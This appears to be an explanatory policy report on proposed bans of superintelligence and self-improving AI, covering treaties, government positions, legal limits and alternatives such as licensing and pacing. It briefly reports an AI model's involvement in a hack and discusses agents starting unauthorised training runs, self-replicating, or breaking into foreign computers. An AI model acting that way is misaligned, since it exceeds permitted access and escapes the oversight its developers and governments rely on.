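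The agreement might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are more specific than the 2025 superintelligence statement, but the council would still have to decide when each was met. The United States and China could disagree, especially if one expected to gain more from restarting.

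### The weak points its drafters acknowledge

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government currently has the will to adopt their agreement, so they propose building up to it, starting with measures that increase transparency and confidence between countries. They also list the agreement's drawbacks. People would miss out on useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and the AI industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could expose secrets, and an authoritarian government could misuse its power over chips and researchers.

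A government could abandon the agreement and quickly use its existing chips for banned work, or it could cheat in secret. If its rivals suspected secret cheating, they would have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to try to build superintelligence first, so even a rumour could restart the race.

The agreement also assumes that training AI will continue to need a lot of computing power. Scher and colleagues already saw early signs of this changing, with models that improve by using more computing power when they answer. They thought their measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but that delay could make the situation worse.

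A treaty signed now would probably need the more invasive controls on running existing models that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid. They wanted a treaty to stop development before anyone trained a model able to automate much of AI research, and the leading companies have already gone some way towards that point.

### What governments were asking for in late 2026

In their official statements in autumn 2026, governments mostly asked for testing, common standards and human control. On September 21, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The published list includes Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

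The leaders want mandatory testing of companies' systems before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents. UN members would also explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states could be a step towards a treaty, because somebody would have to agree on the thresholds. But the leaders don't ask anyone to stop at those thresholds, and they mention neither a ban nor self-improving AI.

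The Future of Life Institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, asked for more in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He wanted every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Four days later, the institute's policy director responded to the leaders' call in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He said countries should press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe, and should pay for hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China. He noted that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had also urged limits on self-improvement. Unlike Aguirre's proposed ban on this line of research, Brakel's limits could allow some of the work to continue.

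Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did name the problem. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on November 30, he called recursive self-improvement "a dangerous tipping point". Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
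- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get it.

Burnham did not ask for a ban, and the guardrails don't mention self-improvement, but the first one could amount to a ban if governments took it literally. Britain's AI Security Institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If nobody can show that people could step in when a stronger system goes wrong, a strict government would have to forbid building it until somebody can show this.

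On November 9, France and five of the September signatories, including Canada and Norway, signed another declaration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format unless the findings are sensitive. Comparable results could eventually help governments agree on where to set a limit.

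### China and the United States

China's leaders also talk about human control of AI. Xi told Trump in Washington on September 24 that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi repeated the point about control in Shenzhen on November 19 and called for closer coordination on safety risks. He doesn't mention self-improvement or ask for a ban in either account.

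Chinese officials have been unenthusiastic about slowing down. In September, Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Musk and Altman agreed. Asked for a response, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A warning from the leading country's companies can look like an attempt to keep others behind, which makes it difficult to change a rival's estimate of p.

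There are signs that opinion in China could change. In *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blogger who follows Chinese AI describes a mid-November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article's author warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan considered it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article did not call for a slowdown and may not reflect official policy.

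Chinese developers are openly pursuing self-improvement. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". To the blogger, Chinese companies now seem to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If Chinese officials think the same way, the payoff table leaves out the view they most likely hold, that nobody will build superintelligence soon. They would then see a treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations as a large sacrifice to prevent something they don't expect.

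The American position is less clear. At the United Nations in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's account. He opposed global rules again in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said he and Xi agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one example, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The administration seems open to a narrow bargain with China but opposed to a system that binds everyone.

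In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls the exchanges the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and the Chinese version has "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel wouldn't limit what either country builds, but it could be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers and the first country's government needed to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack.

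| Position | Mentions self-improving AI? | Asks for a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Call by 22 leaders, September | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute's responses, September | Yes | Aguirre wants every country to halt it; Brakel wants limits until it is safe |
| US and Chinese announcements of an AI dialogue, September | No | No |
| Xi's remarks to Trump, September and November | No | No |
| Burnham's Manchester Compact, November | In the announcement, but not in the four guardrails | No |

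### Should one country go first?

Marcus objected that the Sanders–Casar bill would guarantee that the United States falls behind, because the ban would bind only one country. Some of the strongest supporters of a halt largely agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. After that, frontier development would continue under a government that had not agreed to any limits.

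But China would still have to get from the level at which the United States stopped to superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take. If it would take several years, the United States could pause, see whether China would negotiate, and start again if it refused. If it would take only a few months, a failed pause could let China win the race, a serious danger to anyone who believes the winner would control the superintelligence. Someone who believes nobody would control it has less reason to worry about restarting in time, since joining the race would only make things worse.

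The risk also depends on the size of the American lead. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Work that takes Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger more than 14 months. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

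This comparison covers only two sites, and a Chinese developer could combine several. The six-month estimate also suggests that Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the hardware gap implies, probably because using known methods takes less computing than discovering them. Still, the hardware gap weakens the claim that any American slowdown would immediately give China the lead. The gap supports a temporary pause better than a permanent ban, because a long enough ban would eliminate any lead.

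The gap might also make China more willing to negotiate, since a country that expects to lose a race has a good reason to want it called off. But China may prefer to wait until it can make better chips, and it would find it hard to accept a treaty that froze its disadvantage. The two countries still had major disputes over AI chips and export controls at the November summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). An American offer to relax some controls in return for inspections could appeal to China, but it would also shrink the lead that lets the United States pause without falling behind.

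Legislators can reduce the risk of going first by making a ban conditional. Congress could pass one that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent ban, or one that starts at once and lapses if China crosses an agreed line. A conditional ban is the right policy for a country in the middle range of the payoff table, which wants to stop if its rival does. Hassabis and Amodei have taken a similar position for their companies.

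Nuclear testing is a good precedent for a conditional ban. In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy gave up little, because underground tests remained legal. Other countries could also detect an atmospheric explosion from far away. A training run is much easier to hide, so a conditional AI ban would depend more heavily on inspections.

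Under a conditional law, neither ban would start if each country waited for the other, so the two governments would need to agree on a date. Someone would also have to decide whether the rival had broken the condition, probably using secret intelligence. Companies that wanted to resume work would have an incentive to encourage a finding of a violation. Congress could require an independent panel to review the evidence, though the panel might have to decide within weeks.

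An unconditional ban can also open negotiations. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature three years later. But the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty. The United States could tolerate that partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It might have no comparable protection against a country that secretly built a superintelligence and could control it.

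A ban in a smaller country such as Britain would remove little of the danger from American or Chinese laboratories, but Britain also has less of a lead to lose. Burnham's government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). ControlAI wants national laws first and a treaty built on them. Waiting for international agreement avoids driving Google DeepMind's work abroad for no benefit, but Britain's own rules would then have to wait until Trump agreed, and he has repeatedly opposed global rules.

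Countries without frontier laboratories have some influence over foreign ones. Aguirre wants governments to shut companies out of their markets unless they meet basic safety requirements, including licences before both development and release. If several large economies did this together, an American developer might have to choose between a forbidden research project and its customers in Germany, Canada and Australia. The threat would do little to stop a government-funded project. Control over supplies could have more influence. Every maker of the most advanced chips needs machines from ASML, which is based in the Netherlands, whose prime minister signed the September call.

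## What would a ban cost, and what do its critics propose instead?

Even a ban that every country kept would mean giving up some benefits of more capable AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, listed several on the day Sanders announced his bill. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), he says such AI could "accelerate medical breakthroughs", help scientists, raise productivity and lower prices for American families. He adds that the benefits "are already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative", and that a ban would give China an advantage.

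Castro calls the bill a sweeping ban on future advances. That fairly describes its pause and its precursor clause, which could outlaw most frontier models. A ban on superintelligence alone would block far fewer benefits, because hospitals and companies could keep using their current general models, and developers could keep improving them until they approached the limit.

### Lives lost to delay

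The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped popularise the idea that superintelligence could end humanity, puts the medical objection more strongly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", meaning ageing and ordinary disease. In the paper's simplest model, people choose between having superintelligence now and never having it. Someone with 40 years left to live, who could expect 1,400 if all went well, would gain years on average even at a 97% risk of death, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

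The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people today so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. The model also counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom cautions in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a final judgment would have to include other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

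A moratorium is easier to defend against this argument than a permanent ban is. About 60 million people die each year, so a 20-year delay would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, equal to roughly 15% of the people now alive. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, and each life counts equally, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 15 percentage points. A permanent ban would give up the benefits forever, so it would be justified only if the danger stayed very high forever.

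### Could narrow AI deliver most of the benefits?

Supporters of a ban answer that people could have most of these benefits even with one. Stuart Russell says a country can develop its economy with AI "without having AGI that we don't know how to control", quoted in Hashe's *A global call for AI red lines sounds the alarm*. Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a write-up of a debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, also argues that controllable tools could cure cancer and speed up science.

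AlphaFold is the best evidence for this claim. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and researchers could check its predictions against experiments. Many medical problems have no comparable dataset.

General models have also begun to contribute to science. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses general language models to write and improve programs. It found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers in fewer steps than a method from 1969. It also cut the training time of Google's own Gemini models by about 1%, so a strict ban on AI improving AI would have prohibited part of the project.

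The claim is weakest for income. Much of what businesses pay for today is general. The same model drafts a contract, fixes a program and answers a customer. A company could replace it with many narrow tools, but someone would have to build each one, and some tasks are too varied to make that worthwhile.

Castro's side also needs to prove its case in medicine. A new drug usually needs years of clinical trials, even if an AI designed it. A superintelligence might find more good candidates than a narrow system could, but that alone would not get them to patients quickly. Narrow AI could probably deliver a good share of the medical benefits and a smaller share of the economic ones, though any precise figure for either would be a guess.

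### Code, publication and the H-bomb article

Critics also object that a research ban would have the government telling people what they may study and say. In the United States this is partly a constitutional question, because the First Amendment protects some software as speech.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. US export rules required a licence, as they did for weapons. Federal courts sided with him, but the Supreme Court never heard the case, and the rulings do not bind other courts. The digital-rights group EFF, which challenged the encryption rules at the time, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns.

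In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) predict that courts will probably extend First Amendment protection to training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably not to weights, which are numeric instructions to a machine. Congress could therefore restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of a training method.

A law that stops people from publishing research would be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, which courts presume is unconstitutional. To justify one on national security grounds, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium on AI development could come close to a prior restraint if courts decide that the First Amendment covers such development. One legal reason to prefer a licence to a ban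 is that a licensing system faces an easier test if it sets clear standards, decides quickly, lets applicants go to court and makes the government justify each refusal.

The United States has classified a whole field of ideas once before. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "restricted data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government declassifies it. The information is "born secret", so a private physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without ever seeing a government document, could not legally publish it.

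The government tested this idea in court in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government replied that the article combined concepts nobody had published together. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication. Warren didn't think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country skip approaches that don't work and build one sooner.

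Warren based the decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously harm free speech, but people could correct that kind of mistake later, whereas wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war. Supporters of an AI ban reason in much the same way.

The secret lasted about six months. Other newspapers then published a letter that disclosed it, and the government dropped the case, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The magazine printed the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the government can make ideas secret from the moment someone thinks of them.

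The case offers only limited support for keeping AI research secret. Hydrogen bombs had already exploded, so Warren knew what the information could lead to. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. A leak of AI research could also matter more than a leak of the hydrogen bomb secret. Someone who learned that secret still needed a large industry to build a bomb, but someone who learned a better training method might be able to use it on chips they already owned.

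Some supporters would go further than the Atomic Energy Act. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, includes a draft treaty. Its *Article VIII* would forbid anyone to share banned research, including by "teaching" or "publishing" it. The restricted fields include more efficient AI chips and any approach to AI other than machine learning. Signing the treaty wouldn't allow the US government to enforce all of this, because a treaty can't override the Constitution. A ban on large training runs would avoid most of the problem, since scientists could still publish their ideas.

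Companies would probably sue in either case. In 2026 xAI challenged a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by pressing developers to change how they train their models, according to R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*.

### Power in the hands of the enforcer

An agency that can forbid AI research can also use that power against its critics. EFF gives a recent example of how this might happen. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions. The government later used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut those models down altogether.

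Officials said they feared that people would use the models to find and exploit software flaws. EFF answers that rival models had similar abilities and faced only voluntary testing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models returned after several weeks. Whatever its motive, the government needed no new ban to act against the models, and a law as broad as the Sanders–Casar precursor clause would have given it many more ways to do so.

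*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that banning one more technology won't lead to totalitarianism "any more than nuclear arms treaties" did. It says a ban today wouldn't need to be very invasive, because cutting-edge AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips, but a ban in ten years might have to cover people's laptops.

This is a good answer for a ban on large training runs, which would mostly affect a few rich companies, but a poor one for the same website's Article VIII, under which one division of an international agency could change the definition of restricted research and move work from "controlled" to "banned". A legislature can reduce the danger by keeping for itself the power to widen the ban and letting courts review the agency's decisions.

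Legislators must also decide whether the ban applies to the government. ControlAI's British bill would bind the Crown. But *A Narrow Path* would let an international laboratory do research that is illegal for everyone else, and whoever controlled that laboratory could gain a monopoly on the most powerful AI. Supporters can fairly reply that without a ban, the winner of the AI race might get the same monopoly with no international control.

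### Work that moves elsewhere

Critics quoted in Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* say a ban "would drive research underground – or into the hands of less trustworthy state actors". Careful developers are the most likely to obey a ban, so it might leave the field to those who care less about safety.

Suppose a careful laboratory would build superintelligence in three years, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careless one would take five years, with a 40% chance. A ban that stopped only the careful laboratory would delay superintelligence by two years but double the risk. If the chances were instead 90% and 95%, it would hardly matter who built it, and two more years to strengthen the ban could be very valuable. The objection is most persuasive to people who think careful developers can succeed.

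ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence itself, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a purely American halt to data centers, partly because companies could move the work abroad. It also acknowledges that stopping American companies wherever they operate would still leave foreign ones free to continue. Moving a large project would at least be slow and visible, because it needs chips, electricity and a government willing to host it, but a small team could move much more easily.

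### A sudden jump when the ban ends

Progress can also build up during a moratorium and then arrive all at once. Suppose a four-year moratorium stops only large training runs. If better methods halve the computation needed every eight months, a given amount of computation will achieve by the end what would have taken 64 times as much at the start. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, it will also be 16 times as large. The day the moratorium ends, a developer could start a training run effectively about 1,000 times as large as before. Without the moratorium, developers would have made that jump in smaller steps and could have tested the models along the way.

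The jump would probably be smaller than in the example, because researchers who can't run large experiments will discover fewer methods that work at scale. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train frontier models with them. But they would still want chips to run existing models, and could switch those chips to training later.

A stricter ban would reduce the build-up by limiting chips and research too. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a single paper in 2017 made today's language models practical, and argues that further breakthroughs could make superintelligence impossible to stop. But restrictions on research do the most harm to free speech and require the most surveillance, and a government that avoids them has to accept more build-up.

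Regulators could lift a moratorium gradually. If the legal limit rose tenfold each year, a thousandfold increase would take three years, and regulators could stop raising it if a model did something alarming. This is an argument against a moratorium that expires all at once on a fixed date.

### What the critics would do instead

Castro wants safety research, testing and security work to go on while AI becomes more capable. Others have proposed more specific rules.

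| Policy | What it assumes | Relation to a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Licences that require safety tests | A regulator can tell a safe model from a dangerous one | A possible step, because the regulator can refuse every application |
| Release rules based on measured danger | Tests find the danger in time, and the danger mostly begins at release | A true alternative |
| Red lines on specific uses and behaviour | Governments can agree on the lines, and developers can keep models from crossing them | Depends on the line |
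| Tools for pacing automated AI development | People will recognise when to slow down, and the tools will be ready | A step, unless it replaces any decision to slow down |

**Licences** already govern aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. Mark and Scher note that an American nuclear plant needs one approval for construction and another for operation. The AI equivalent would be one approval before training and another before release. According to Metaverse Imagen, Tegmark's version of licensing wouldn't mention superintelligence at all. Developers would have to show that their systems won't cause particular harms, so building a superintelligence would be illegal unless its developer could show this.

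The biggest practical problem may be that regulators move too slowly. Under ordinary US procedure, an agency can need more than 200 days to get permission to collect a new set of information from companies. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure. An exempt agency could keep up with the technology, but it would have fewer checks on its power.

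**Release rules** let a company build what it likes but make release depend on test results. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, would extend this idea to development by having companies pause together when a model showed dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has made a similar promise about its "critical" risk level. After the Hugging Face hack, several outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI might have reached that level, but the company did not confirm this at the time. A promise to pause does little to constrain a company that alone decides whether the condition applies.

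A rule that covered only the release of models would not have prevented that hack, because one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes safeguards inside the laboratory, which would cover this gap. For example, developers would need tools to detect agents that start unauthorised training runs, and would have to understand how their systems are trained and tested even as AI takes over the work. These rules would leave automated AI research legal, but they assume that people can still follow what the agents are doing.

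**Red lines** are bans on particular acts. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Gary Marcus, who opposes the Sanders–Casar bill. The campaign gives examples but doesn't endorse any specific line, which probably helped it attract supporters. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted that American opposition would keep the campaign from changing much. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement.

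Some of the campaign's examples have little to do with superintelligence, such as bans on AI-generated child abuse material and on systems that pose as humans. Others are close to a category ban, such as one that would prohibit developing any system "capable of replicating or significantly improving" itself without explicit human authorisation. The company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, signed the Call, although it wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

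A red line can prohibit an act or the ability to perform it. World Economic Forum (2025) describes red lines against acts, such as "engaging in" unauthorised self-replication. A model that could copy itself but never did would be legal under that rule and illegal under the campaign's example. A ban on the act is easier for companies to accept, but it takes effect only after a system has done what it forbids.

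**Pacing** means having tools to slow automated AI research in case that becomes necessary. Laboratory staff called for such tools in "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter that Amodei signed and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count in which about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, with a higher share among the best-known staff.

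Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, also signed, though he had dismissed the 2025 superintelligence statement as counterproductive. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one "would be negligent". Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. He argued that an engineer would close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large.

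The tools the letter asks for would also help enforce a ban, which likewise requires a way to check what rival laboratories are doing. That makes the letter a natural first step for people who want a ban. But companies could cite the tools as progress and keep accelerating while governments build them.

A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent checks, because AI may be advancing faster than governments can act. But competitors that agree to slow down could face antitrust suits, a problem OpenAI's Geoff Penington raised when he signed the July letter. Congress might have to pass an exemption before the companies could make a binding deal.
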